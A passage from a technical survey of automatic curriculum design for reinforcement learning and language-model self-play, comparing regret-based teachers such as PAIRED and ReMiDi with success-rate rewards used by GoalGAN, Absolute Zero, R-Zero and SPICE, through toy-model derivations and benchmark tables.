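Regret(d) = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)) − 1/(1 + e^−(s−d)).

The regret is largest at d = (a + s)/2, halfway between the two skills. A small increase in difficulty lowers both success rates, and it raises the regret as long as the student's rate falls faster. Each solver's rate falls fastest when the difficulty equals that solver's skill, and equally fast at equal distances above and below it. The student's rate therefore falls faster until the difficulty reaches the midpoint, after which the second solver's rate falls faster and the regret shrinks.

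| Second solver's lead, a − s | Student's success rate at the midpoint | Second solver's success rate | Regret | Chance of a mixed result in 8 student attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 97.7% |

If the second solver's skill stays fixed, the preferred difficulty rises by half a unit for every unit of skill the student gains. When the student catches up, regret is zero at every difficulty, so the teacher has no signal to learn from. If both solvers improve at the same rate, the preferred difficulty rises at that rate too. The second solver therefore has to stay ahead of the student, but not too far ahead, because the top row of the table has the highest regret but the least for the student to learn.

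A perfect second solver would succeed on every feasible task, so the regret would equal the student's failure rate, 1 − p. Maximizing regret would then be the same as rewarding failure with impossible tasks ruled out. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) cites 2021 work by Gur and others that raised this problem and described cases where a regret-maximizing teacher sets tasks too hard to learn from.

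Dennis and colleagues reply that a reward for speed favours easier tasks. With a limit of 250 steps, a second solver scores 0.93 if it reaches the goal in 20 steps and 0.64 if it needs 100. If the student fails both mazes, the teacher gets a higher reward for the one that takes 20 steps. The teacher's reward is therefore highest for the easiest maze that the student fails and the second solver solves. Similarly, Alice's reward in 2017 fell with each step she took, which led her to set quick tasks. The argument assumes that mazes that take longer are harder, and it doesn't apply to tasks scored only as right or wrong.

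In practice, PAIRED's teacher can get a reward for tasks of intermediate difficulty even when the two solvers are equally good. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues let both solvers attempt each maze several times and subtract the student's average score from the second solver's best. Suppose each makes eight attempts, scored 1 or 0, with the same success rate *p*. The expected reward is then 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p, which is zero for impossible and trivial tasks and peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 0.26.

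### A second solver that stops learning

Dennis and colleagues worried that the second solver might get stuck, leaving the teacher no reason to build anything more complex than that solver could handle. Their theory shows that, at equilibrium, the student does at least as well as the second solver on every maze, even if the teacher and the second solver do not coordinate, because the student could always copy the second solver's policy. This guarantee offers little protection if the second solver is weak.

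Dennis and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trained a population of solvers and rewarded the teacher with the best solver's score minus the population's average. The second used two solvers and treated whichever did better on a given maze as the second solver. Students trained with either remedy solved shorter mazes than those trained with the original version. They also did worse on the test mazes, though still better than students trained on random layouts or by a teacher rewarded for the student's failure. Dennis and colleagues did not show that the second solver in the original version actually stalled, so that worry remained a hypothesis.

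Regret gives the teacher no reason to prefer impossible tasks, but it also doesn't help the teacher find feasible ones at the start of training, when neither solver can do much and nearly every task has a regret of zero. In another version of the maze experiment, where the teacher chose the contents of the grid square by square, the students solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the usual version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained teacher built mostly impossible mazes, which gave the solvers nothing to learn and the teacher no regret to increase.

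### The teacher and the second solver are allies

In PAIRED, the second solver's reward is also the regret. On any single maze, this differs little from rewarding it with its own score, because it cannot affect the student's score. But Dennis and colleagues found that both solvers learned to solve longer mazes when trained on their ordinary scores instead of the regret. They suggest that the regret had been a noisy reward because the other solver's results varied.

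The alliance between the teacher and the second solver has a larger effect on which mazes the teacher builds. If the second solver usually turns left, the teacher can earn a reward by putting goals on the left. The student would then learn to look left too, and the teacher would need another way to earn a reward. This can be useful practice, but the student may learn the second solver's habits instead of how to solve generally harder mazes.

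The second theorem, however, requires this alliance between the teacher and the second solver, because it treats them as one player. Both alternative versions broke the alliance by removing the fixed second solver. Dennis and colleagues take the weaker results of these versions as a sign that coordination helps, but both versions also calculated regret differently, so the lost coordination may not be the cause.

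### Regret that no student can remove

The alliance becomes a problem when the student lacks information it needs. Beukman and colleagues use a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm. The student cannot see which arm is correct. It scores 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so the best it can do is guess, which scores 0 on average. A solver that knew the answer would score 1, so the student's regret remains 1 however long it trains. In ordinary mazes, scores range from 0 to 0.9, so regret is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep setting T-mazes, even if the student could still improve on ordinary ones.

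Beukman and colleagues call this "irreducible regret" and tested its effect by computing regret exactly instead of using a second solver. The training program drew the student's tasks from a store of high-regret tasks. As predicted, it trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the program could blindfold the student, and it selected mostly blindfolded mazes. The student still learned to solve many ordinary mazes, so tasks with irreducible regret can still be useful practice.

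The result is starker in a game with 64 levers, where the one correct lever earns 1 and the others earn −1. The program chooses whether to show the student the correct lever, and hiding it multiplies the reward by 10. Guessing then scores about −9.7 on average, while a solver that knew the answer would score 10, so the regret is about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. The program almost always hid the answer, and the student failed even when it could see which lever to pull.

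PAIRED can fall into this trap too, even though its second solver cannot see the goal in a T-maze either. If both solvers guess, their average scores are equal. But a teacher allied with the second solver could always put the goal on the left while that solver always turned left, and both could switch sides once the student learned to turn left. Taking the second solver's best score over several attempts would have a similar effect without coordination, because one of its guesses will probably be right.

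Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), which trains the student in stages. The first stage maximizes regret as usual. The next excludes tasks that look the same to the student as those from the first stage, and maximizes regret over the rest. It updates the student's behaviour only in situations the student could not have met in the earlier tasks, so the student keeps what it learned from them. In the lever game, the student trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way scored 257 at walking, compared with −50 for one trained on exact regret alone.

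This requires knowing which observations each task can produce. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this in their experiments, but it may be impractical elsewhere. They also designed those experiments to have a lot of irreducible regret, and acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to the fact that a single policy can often do well on every task, and partly to existing methods measuring regret only roughly and so not maximizing it very accurately.

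### Rough measures of regret can favour solved tasks

Many later methods have no second solver and instead estimate regret from the student's results and the network that predicts its score. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two such estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest score the student has achieved on a task and subtracts its predicted score, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Positive Value Loss (PVL) measures how much better an attempt went than predicted and counts any shortfall as zero.

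Suppose a success scores 1 and the student has solved a task at least once. If the student's predicted score equals its success rate *p*, MaxMC gives the true regret, 1 − *p*. But the prediction may be wrong. If the student always solves one task but predicts a score of 0.6, MaxMC gives 0.4. If it solves another task half the time but predicts 0.7, MaxMC gives 0.3, so the task it has already mastered gets priority.

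Rutherford and colleagues found this kind of error in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly from those an agent trained with MaxMC never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC scores rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with p(1 − p), a measure that is highest for tasks the agent solves half the time. PVL correlated weakly with that measure, but it varied so much that many solved layouts also scored highly. The true regret on a solvable task falls as the success rate rises, so a score that rises with the success rate favours the wrong tasks.

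They suspect the cause is poor prediction, since the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings. Choosing tasks by regret worked well where they could calculate it exactly, so the theory may be sound even if these approximations are not. Training on layouts that the agent solved sometimes but not always gave better results than methods based on the two scores, both in JaxNav and in two families of grid worlds. The finding doesn't directly count against PAIRED, which compares two solvers' actual scores instead of predicting them.

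### Two students with a teacher each

PAIRED has one student and one second solver, and its teacher benefits only when the second solver is ahead. Du and colleagues point out that this can cause trouble if the skills of the two diverge too quickly. Their method, Curriculum Self-Play (CuSP), trains two students, Alice and Bob, and gives each a teacher of its own. Neither student sets goals here, so this Alice has a different job from the one in the robot experiments. If R_A and R_B are the students' scores on the same goal, the rewards are

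Alice's teacher: R_A − R_B

Bob's teacher: R_B − R_A

Alice's teacher looks for goals that Alice can reach and Bob cannot, and Bob's teacher does the reverse. Both students attempt every goal, so each gets some goals that suit its strengths and others that expose its weaknesses. Each student also serves as the second solver for the other.

This should also help when a student forgets something. If Bob can no longer reach a goal that Alice still reaches, R_A − R_B rises, so Alice's teacher is rewarded more for setting that goal again. If Alice forgets the goal instead, her teacher's reward for it falls. PAIRED would then reward no teacher for bringing the goal back, but CuSP would reward Bob's teacher for doing so.

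Judging from the toy model, this works only if the students are good at different things. Suppose that Alice's skill is 4 and Bob's is 2. Alice's teacher earns the most reward at difficulty 3. Bob's teacher gets a negative reward at every difficulty, because Alice is always more likely to succeed, and can bring it closer to zero only by choosing goals that are trivial or hopeless for both students. With real tasks, Bob may be worse overall but still better at certain goals, which his teacher could usefully set.

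Du and colleagues tested CuSP on simulated tasks that included walking to a target, tossing a ball and picking up a block. On goals outside the training range, it generally matched or beat the alternatives, including random goals and self-play with imitation. In the walking task, it was the only method that learned to reach a target far to the right, although the walker got there using its torso. In another test, they added a third coordinate, which the arm could not control, to the goals of a reaching task. This lowered CuSP's success rate less than it lowered those of random goals and GoalGAN, which trains a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty. These results come from only three training runs per method.

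CuSP also gives each teacher a bonus for varied goals and a memory of past goals, and it keeps updating the regrets in that memory as the students change. Du and colleagues found that both the bonus and the updated memory were crucial. When they used regret alone, the students did not learn well, even with two teachers. One reason may be that regret is close to zero almost everywhere while both students are unskilled. In a separate test, they used an artificial reward that was flat except for one small peak. The training method with the variety bonus found the peak, but two standard alternatives got stuck on the flat part.

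## Rewarding according to the student's success rate

Regret depends on a second solver that stays ahead of the student, whereas the success rate *p* requires only the student's own attempts. Many self-play systems for language models compute the teacher's reward from *p* alone. Such a reward, called a difficulty reward here, favours harder tasks as the student learns. In the toy model, the teacher has to raise *d* by one unit for every unit of skill the student gains to keep the gap between skill and difficulty at whatever value earns it the most reward. The designs differ mainly in how hard the task with the highest reward is for the student.

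### Five reward shapes

The simplest design accepts every task within a range of success rates and treats them all as equally good. GoalGAN, the method introduced in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018), counts a goal as suitable if the student reaches it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

A second option is to reward the teacher with p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. This is the variance of the pass/fail mark on a single attempt. It is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds, and highest when the student succeeds half the time.

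Absolute Zero gives its teacher a reward of 1 − p̂, or 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) rewards the teacher most when half of the student's answers agree. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) writes a reward of this shape as 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) computes the variance v = p̂(1 − p̂) and sets the reward to exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02), a bell-shaped function that reaches 1 when half the attempts succeed.

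| Reward | Formula | p = 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalGAN | 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 at p = 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| R-Zero | twice the smaller of p and 1 − p | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SPICE | exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)²/0.02) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

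With the band, the teacher gains nothing by making a task harder until the student has nearly mastered it. In the toy model, a task that starts at the hard edge of the band stays inside it until the student has gained 4.4 units of skill. The three symmetric rewards do push the teacher towards tasks the student solves half the time, but they are the same for a task it solves a quarter of the time as for one it solves three quarters of the time.

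Absolute Zero's reward is much higher for the harder of those two tasks. One argument for this is that a task that starts at 0.25 will pass through 0.5 as the student improves, while the student has nearly mastered a task at 0.75. The formula also appeared in the discussion of regret, where 1 − p was the student's regret against a solver that never fails. Because the reward is 0 at p̂ = 0, the student must solve a task at least once for the teacher to be rewarded, so the teacher doesn't need a second solver to show that the task is feasible. The drawback is that the reward jumps from its minimum to its maximum at the first success. With eight attempts, a task with no successes gets 0 and a task with one gets 0.875, even if that success was a lucky guess.

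### Where p(1 − p) comes from

The variance is more closely related to learning than the other shapes are, because it appears in the gradient of *p*, the direction in which a small change to the student's parameters raises its success rate fastest.

Let π(y) be the probability that the student produces attempt *y*, and let R(y) be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Moving the student's parameters a small step along the score gradient g(y) = ∇ log π(y) makes the attempt more probable. Let g₊ be the average score gradient over successful attempts and g₋ the average over failed ones.

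1. The success rate is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible attempts. Because ∇π(y) = π(y)g(y), its gradient is the sum of π(y)R(y)g(y), which equals p · g₊.
2. The probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. This gives p · g₊ + (1 − p) · g₋ = 0.
3. It follows that p · g₊ = −(1 − p) · g₋. Splitting g₊ into (1 − p) · g₊ + p · g₊ and replacing the second part gives g₊ = (1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

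Substituting this into the first step gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · (g₊ − g₋).

The first factor measures how often two of the student's attempts have different outcomes, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The second measures how much the successful attempts differ from the failed ones. In the toy model, where skill is the only parameter, the second factor is always 1, so the student learns fastest at exactly p = 0.5.

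The student's training method can change the first factor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for a large group, so the average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p). A task with p = 0.1 then counts for 60% as much as one with p = 0.5, compared with 36% without the division.

### Two tasks with the same p can teach different amounts

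A reward of p(1 − p) leaves out the second factor, which can vary a lot between tasks. Suppose the student has to get all *k* steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−s), where *s* is its skill at such steps. The success rate p is then qᵏ, and the second factor is k(1 − q)/(1 − p).

For a one-step task, the factor is 1 at every success rate. For a ten-step task, it is about 2.3 at a success rate of 0.1 and approaches 10 as successes become rarer. A rare success on the ten-step task is so informative because it contains ten correct steps. At *p* = 0.1, the gradient is 0.21 for the ten-step task and 0.09 for the one-step task. The best success rate for learning also depends on the task, since the gradient is largest at *p* = 0.39 for the ten-step task and at *p* = 0.5 for the one-step task. Both gradients vanish as *p* approaches zero, so the student learns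 nothing from impossible tasks.

The direction of the gradient also matters, because a task may be ideal for raising the student's success rate on that task but do little for other tasks. *CompassPlay* therefore replaces the difficulty reward with one that compares the task's gradient with the gradient of the tasks the student is meant to learn.

### Does variance predict improvement?

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different theoretical argument for the variance. They assume that the student maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective makes successful attempts more probable by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to failed ones. The distance between the starting policy and this best policy, measured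 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β.

This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the student has nothing to gain by changing. Bae and colleagues argue that D is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which would mean that tasks with a success rate near one half guarantee the most room for improvement.

The inequality is better read as an approximation for a strong penalty. It fails for p = 0.9 and β = 1, where the exact distance is 0.035, below the supposed minimum of 0.045. When the penalty is weak, the distance no longer peaks near a success rate of one half; with β = 0.1, it peaks at about 0.1. The distance also measures how far the student would ideally move, which is a poor guide to how quickly it gets there. With a weak penalty, the student has most to gain from tasks it seldom solves, but it also seldom sees a success to learn from.

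Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Bae and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on existing mathematics problems. They had the models attempt each problem 16 times and kept only problems whose success rate fell within a range centered on one half, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 4.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and 4.5 points higher for the larger one. The filtered runs overtook ordinary GRPO in less than half as many updates. The smaller model's largest gain, 10 points on AIME, amounts to only three more problems, since each is worth about 3.3 points.

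People wrote the problems in these experiments, so there was no teacher. The results support giving the student tasks of intermediate difficulty, but a teacher trained with a difficulty reward may not produce tasks as useful as the ones people wrote.

### More attempts make Absolute Zero's tasks harder

The table of shapes assumes that *p* is known exactly, but the teacher's reward depends on p̂, the share of the student's *n* attempts that succeed. For Absolute Zero, this changes which tasks give the teacher the highest expected reward.

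On average, 1 − p̂ equals 1 − p. The exception for p̂ = 0 removes a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exception for p̂ = 1 changes nothing, because 1 − p̂ is already zero there. The teacher's expected reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)).

| Attempts n | Expected reward at p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | Best-paid success rate |
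|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With more attempts, the student is more likely to solve a very hard task at least once, so the teacher can set harder tasks without losing its reward. In the toy model, the task that earns the teacher the most reward is about 0.5 units above the student's skill with 4 attempts, 1.1 units with 8 and 1.6 units with 16. Raising *n* therefore makes the curriculum harder, even if the aim is only to measure *p* more accurately.

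This is not necessarily harmful. At the success rate that earns the teacher the highest reward, 82% of groups of 4 attempts contain both successes and failures, as do 91% of groups of 8 and 95% of groups of 16. The share of groups with a single success, which give the noisiest signal, also falls from 37% for groups of 4 to 26% for groups of 8 and 17% for groups of 16.

PAIRED's teacher has the same expected reward as Absolute Zero's if PAIRED's two solvers are equally good and each make *n* attempts, as Absolute Zero's solver does. With two attempts, this expected reward is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, and it peaks when p is one half.

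With the variance, by contrast, a small number of attempts lowers the whole curve but leaves its peak at one half, because the average value of p̂(1 − p̂) is (1 − 1/n) · p(1 − p). The rewards in the R-Zero and SPICE rows keep their peaks there too, because they are symmetric. GoalGAN's band becomes less flat. With ten attempts or fewer, p̂ lies between 0.1 and 0.9 whenever the results are mixed, so the chance of a task counting as suitable is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, which also peaks at one half. With four attempts, for example, any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1 would give the same labels, which may partly explain why Florensa and colleagues found that moving the limits hardly mattered.

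### Absolute Zero's training loop and results

Absolute Zero starts with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. Before training begins, the model writes more programs. During training, the teacher sees several past tasks at each step and has to write a different one.

Besides predicting a program's output, the student does two other kinds of task. In one, it gets a program and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In the other, it gets a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also works on examples it has not seen. A new program must run without an error, avoid certain risky packages, and give the same output when run twice.

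The student trains on all valid tasks, including those it always fails or always solves, so the teacher's reward only influences what the teacher writes later. The student's update compares each reward with the average for that type of task, instead of with other attempts at the same task. A task that the student always fails can therefore still change the student's parameters. These changes are noise that averages out to zero, because the gradient of the success rate *p* is zero when *p* is zero.

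Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares these models with others trained on problems that people wrote or selected. All of them start from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Starting model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
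| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| None | Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The improvement in mathematics is striking, since the student practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues also emphasize that the coder version beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general version of Qwen, and when Absolute Zero began from the same version, it finished 1.8 points behind. The overall lead therefore depends partly on the starting model, though training without any curated problems still came close to training with 57,000 of them.

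Larger coder models improved more. The average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from SimpleRL-Zoo. These gains come from the whole system, not just from training the teacher, since leaving the teacher untrained lowered the general version's average by only 1.4 points.

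### R-Zero rewards disagreement

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student, and trains them separately over several iterations. The teacher writes questions from scratch. R-Zero has no Python interpreter to supply correct answers, so it treats the student's most common answer to each question as correct (a pseudo-label).

R-Zero's reward therefore depends on the share of the student's answers that match the most common one. This share equals the success rate only if the most common answer is right. Suppose the student answers 12 in four of eight attempts and gives a different answer in each of the other four. The teacher gets the full reward of 1, even if all eight answers are wrong. If all eight attempts make the same mistake, the teacher gets nothing, although the question is clearly too hard. The reward favors questions the student is uncertain about.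 These are useful only while the pseudo-labels are mostly right, and the pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on.

Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 points on general reasoning. They also report that the general-reasoning average rose by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 points for OctoThinker-3B after three iterations.

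Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base for their SPICE experiments and found smaller gains of about 4.7 points on seven mathematics benchmarks and 2.1 points on four general ones. Differences in the benchmarks, prompts and marking could explain some of the gap, so the two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other.

### SPICE takes its answers from documents

SPICE uses a single model for both roles. The teacher reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The student must answer without seeing the passage. Questions either have four options or require a free-form answer, such as a number or an expression. The student's eight attempts at each question are used both to calculate the teacher's reward and to train the student. The teacher receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted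 question, but a reward of 0.04 for a valid question that the student always fails.

Liu and colleagues trained four models and compared SPICE with R-Zero, Absolute Zero and a student that received questions from a fixed teacher with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average score over all eleven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Fixed 32B teacher | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
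|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with every model, but its reward is only one of several ways it differs from the other methods. Its use of documents probably matters more than its reward. Without them, SPICE's score on Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 43.9 to 40.7, the same as Absolute Zero's. Absolute Zero and R-Zero scored within 1.4 points of each other on all four models, even though their rewards favour different success rates and their tasks have little in common.

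### Which shape works best?

Two experiments changed only the teacher's reward, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues tested four rewards in SPICE, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The threshold reward in the table is 1 when the student's attempts at a task have mixed results and 0 when they all have the same result.

| Teacher's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning |
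|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Threshold | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The two rewards with a clear peak at a success rate of one half performed best. The threshold reward is also centred there, but with eight attempts it is nearly flat between 0.25 and 0.75, so it gives the teacher little guidance. The Absolute Zero row needs some caution because its general-reasoning average is identical to that of the complete Absolute Zero system, which trained on code without documents.

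Multiple-choice questions may also have put Absolute Zero's reward at a disadvantage. A student that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, that is almost exactly the success rate at which this reward peaks, so the teacher would earn the most for questions the student knows nothing about. But this can't be the whole explanation, because blind guessing also produces the disagreement that R-Zero rewards.

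Chae and colleagues made the opposite change, replacing Absolute Zero's reward with 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's success must come more from other parts of the system than from its reward.

Neither experiment shows how much its results would vary between runs. *CompassPlay* gives an idea of the likely variation. It trained a 7-billion-parameter coder model with Absolute Zero's reward three times, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for the coding average and 1.1 points for mathematics. A drop of 2% in one run, or a gap of 0.6 points between the R-Zero and SPICE rewards in mathematics, could easily be chance. The gap of about 4 points between the Absolute Zero and SPICE rewards in general reasoning is less likely to be chance. The best reward shape may also depend on the kind of task, as the ten-step example suggests.

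### Teaching a generator to hit a target success rate

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE train their teachers by trial and error, using the difficulty reward as feedback. GoalGAN's teacher is instead a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into goals, such as positions for a four-legged robot to reach, and the discriminator learns to recognize goals whose success rate falls inside the band.

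Each iteration has four steps:

1. The generator proposes new goals, and the system adds some old ones so that the student doesn't forget them.
2. The student practises on these goals.
3. The system measures how often the student reached each goal, and labels the goal 1 if the share lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and 0 otherwise.
4. The discriminator learns from these labels, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator takes for suitable ones.

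Goals labelled 0 also help train the discriminator, as examples of what the generator should avoid. They matter early in training, when few goals fall inside the band. The method relies on similar goals being similarly difficult, so that practising one goal helps the student occasionally reach nearby goals.

GoalGAN needs several attempts at each goal to estimate the success rate. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen et al., 2019) avoids this by adding a third network, the judge, which learns from the result of every attempt to predict whether the student will reach a given goal. One attempt per goal is enough because the judge also learns from attempts at similar goals.

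The teacher in this method, called the setter, receives random numbers and a target success rate *f*. It is trained to produce a goal that the judge predicts the student will reach with probability *f*. The loss is the squared difference between the judge's prediction and *f*, with both converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Because the judge is a network, the training algorithm can compute how a small change to the goal would change the prediction, and adjust the setter accordingly. The judge's parameters stay fixed during this step, so the setter can't reduce its loss by making the judge less accurate.

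The method also draws a new *f* for each goal, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, instead of aiming for a single difficulty. In the toy model, the matching difficulty is s − log(f/(1 − f)), so the whole range of tasks moves up with the student's skill. If the student made eight attempts at each task, 78% of the groups would contain both successes and failures. Always aiming for a success rate of one half would raise this to 99%, but the wide range gives the judge easy, moderate and hard goals to learn from. It also makes the result depend less on whether one half is really the best target.

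The judge's predictions can be wrong, especially for goals unlike any the student has tried, so the setter might produce a goal that the judge wrongly rates as suitable. Here the student attempts the goals that the setter proposes, and its results can correct such mistakes.

Two further losses guide the setter. One makes it more likely to produce goals that the student has already reached, even by accident while attempting something else, since those goals are certainly feasible. The other rewards variety among the goals. Racanière and colleagues tested all three losses in a simulated 3D room, where the student had to find or create a view of a particular colour or pair of colours, and in a grid world, where it combined coloured objects. For colour pairs, removing any one of the losses made the student much worse. In the grid world, the loss for the success rate mattered less than the other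 two, which were necessary. Without it, the student learned about as well, though less consistently.

Racanière and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of GoalGAN, using the same student and computing resources. The two did about equally well when the student only had to reach a location. On the colour tasks, GoalGAN did worse, and its goals tended to be too easy. Racanière and colleagues suspect that its discriminator used most of its capacity to tell possible colours from impossible ones, leaving little for judging how hard the possible ones were. Each result is an average of only three runs.

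## Rewarding the student's improvement

With a difficulty reward, the teacher earns the same reward for a geometry problem and a puzzle about calendar dates if the student solves them equally often, even if the student is meant to learn geometry. The alternative is to reward the teacher for learning progress, the change in the student's performance from training on a task.

The toy model shows when this makes a difference. There, training on a task raises the student's skill in proportion to p(1 − p). If p_ref is the student's success rate on the problems it is ultimately meant to solve, its improvement on those problems is proportional to

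p(1 − p) · p_ref(1 − p_ref).

The second factor is the same for every task, so with a single skill the teacher does best by setting tasks the student solves half the time, as with the variance reward. Measuring improvement is worth the extra work only if tasks exercise different skills.

### The slope of a learning curve

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), the teacher picks tasks from a fixed list instead of writing them. Each time the student practises a task, the teacher's reward is the change in the student's score since it last practised that task. Because single scores are noisy, some versions fit a straight line through several recent scores and use its slope. The teacher favours tasks with a steep slope in either direction, since a falling score means the student is forgetting.

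They tested this on adding numbers of up to nine digits and on finding a target in Minecraft mazes. An agent that trained only on the hardest maze, with four rooms separated by walls and lava, made no progress. When the teacher chose among five kinds of maze, the agent it taught did about as well as one trained on a hand-tuned curriculum. In one version of the addition task the teacher beat the best manual curriculum, but in another the manual curriculum was hard to beat and choosing tasks at random was competitive.

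Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, measured progress by the student's loss, which is lower when the student gives more probability to the right answer. Their simplest signal, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on an example after one training step on that same example. It takes little compute, but they showed that its expected value is the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradients. A teacher that maximizes it will therefore prefer the noisier of two equally useful tasks. Measuring the drop on a fresh example of the same task removes this bias but makes the signal noisier. They also measured the drop on the final target task, but this signal tends to vary a lot, and early in training the student may be unable to improve on the target at all.

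On a copying task, the student learned somewhat faster with each of the three signals than with randomly chosen tasks, while training directly on the target task failed completely. Graves and colleagues still found random choice surprisingly hard to beat. They suspect this is because the tasks on which the student is improving fastest dominate its updates even when tasks are chosen at random.

The measured change in the student's success rate is noisy because it is a small difference between two uncertain estimates. If the success rate is about one half and each estimate uses eight attempts, the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.25. A single training step might raise the success rate by only 0.01. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 5,000 attempts before the step and another 5,000 after it.

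Averaging over many past scores reduces the noise but delays the signal. A task that the student has just become able to learn still has a flat record, so its slope can't rise until the teacher happens to pick it. In *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020), slope-based teachers did significantly worse on the addition task than a method that accounts for how well the student has mastered each task. An agent with a slope-based teacher also never earned a positive return on a series of obstructed mazes.

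When a teacher writes its own tasks, each task is new, so the student has no earlier score on it to compare with. The system must either train the student on the task and test it again, or predict the effect of that training.

### SOAR trains the student to find out

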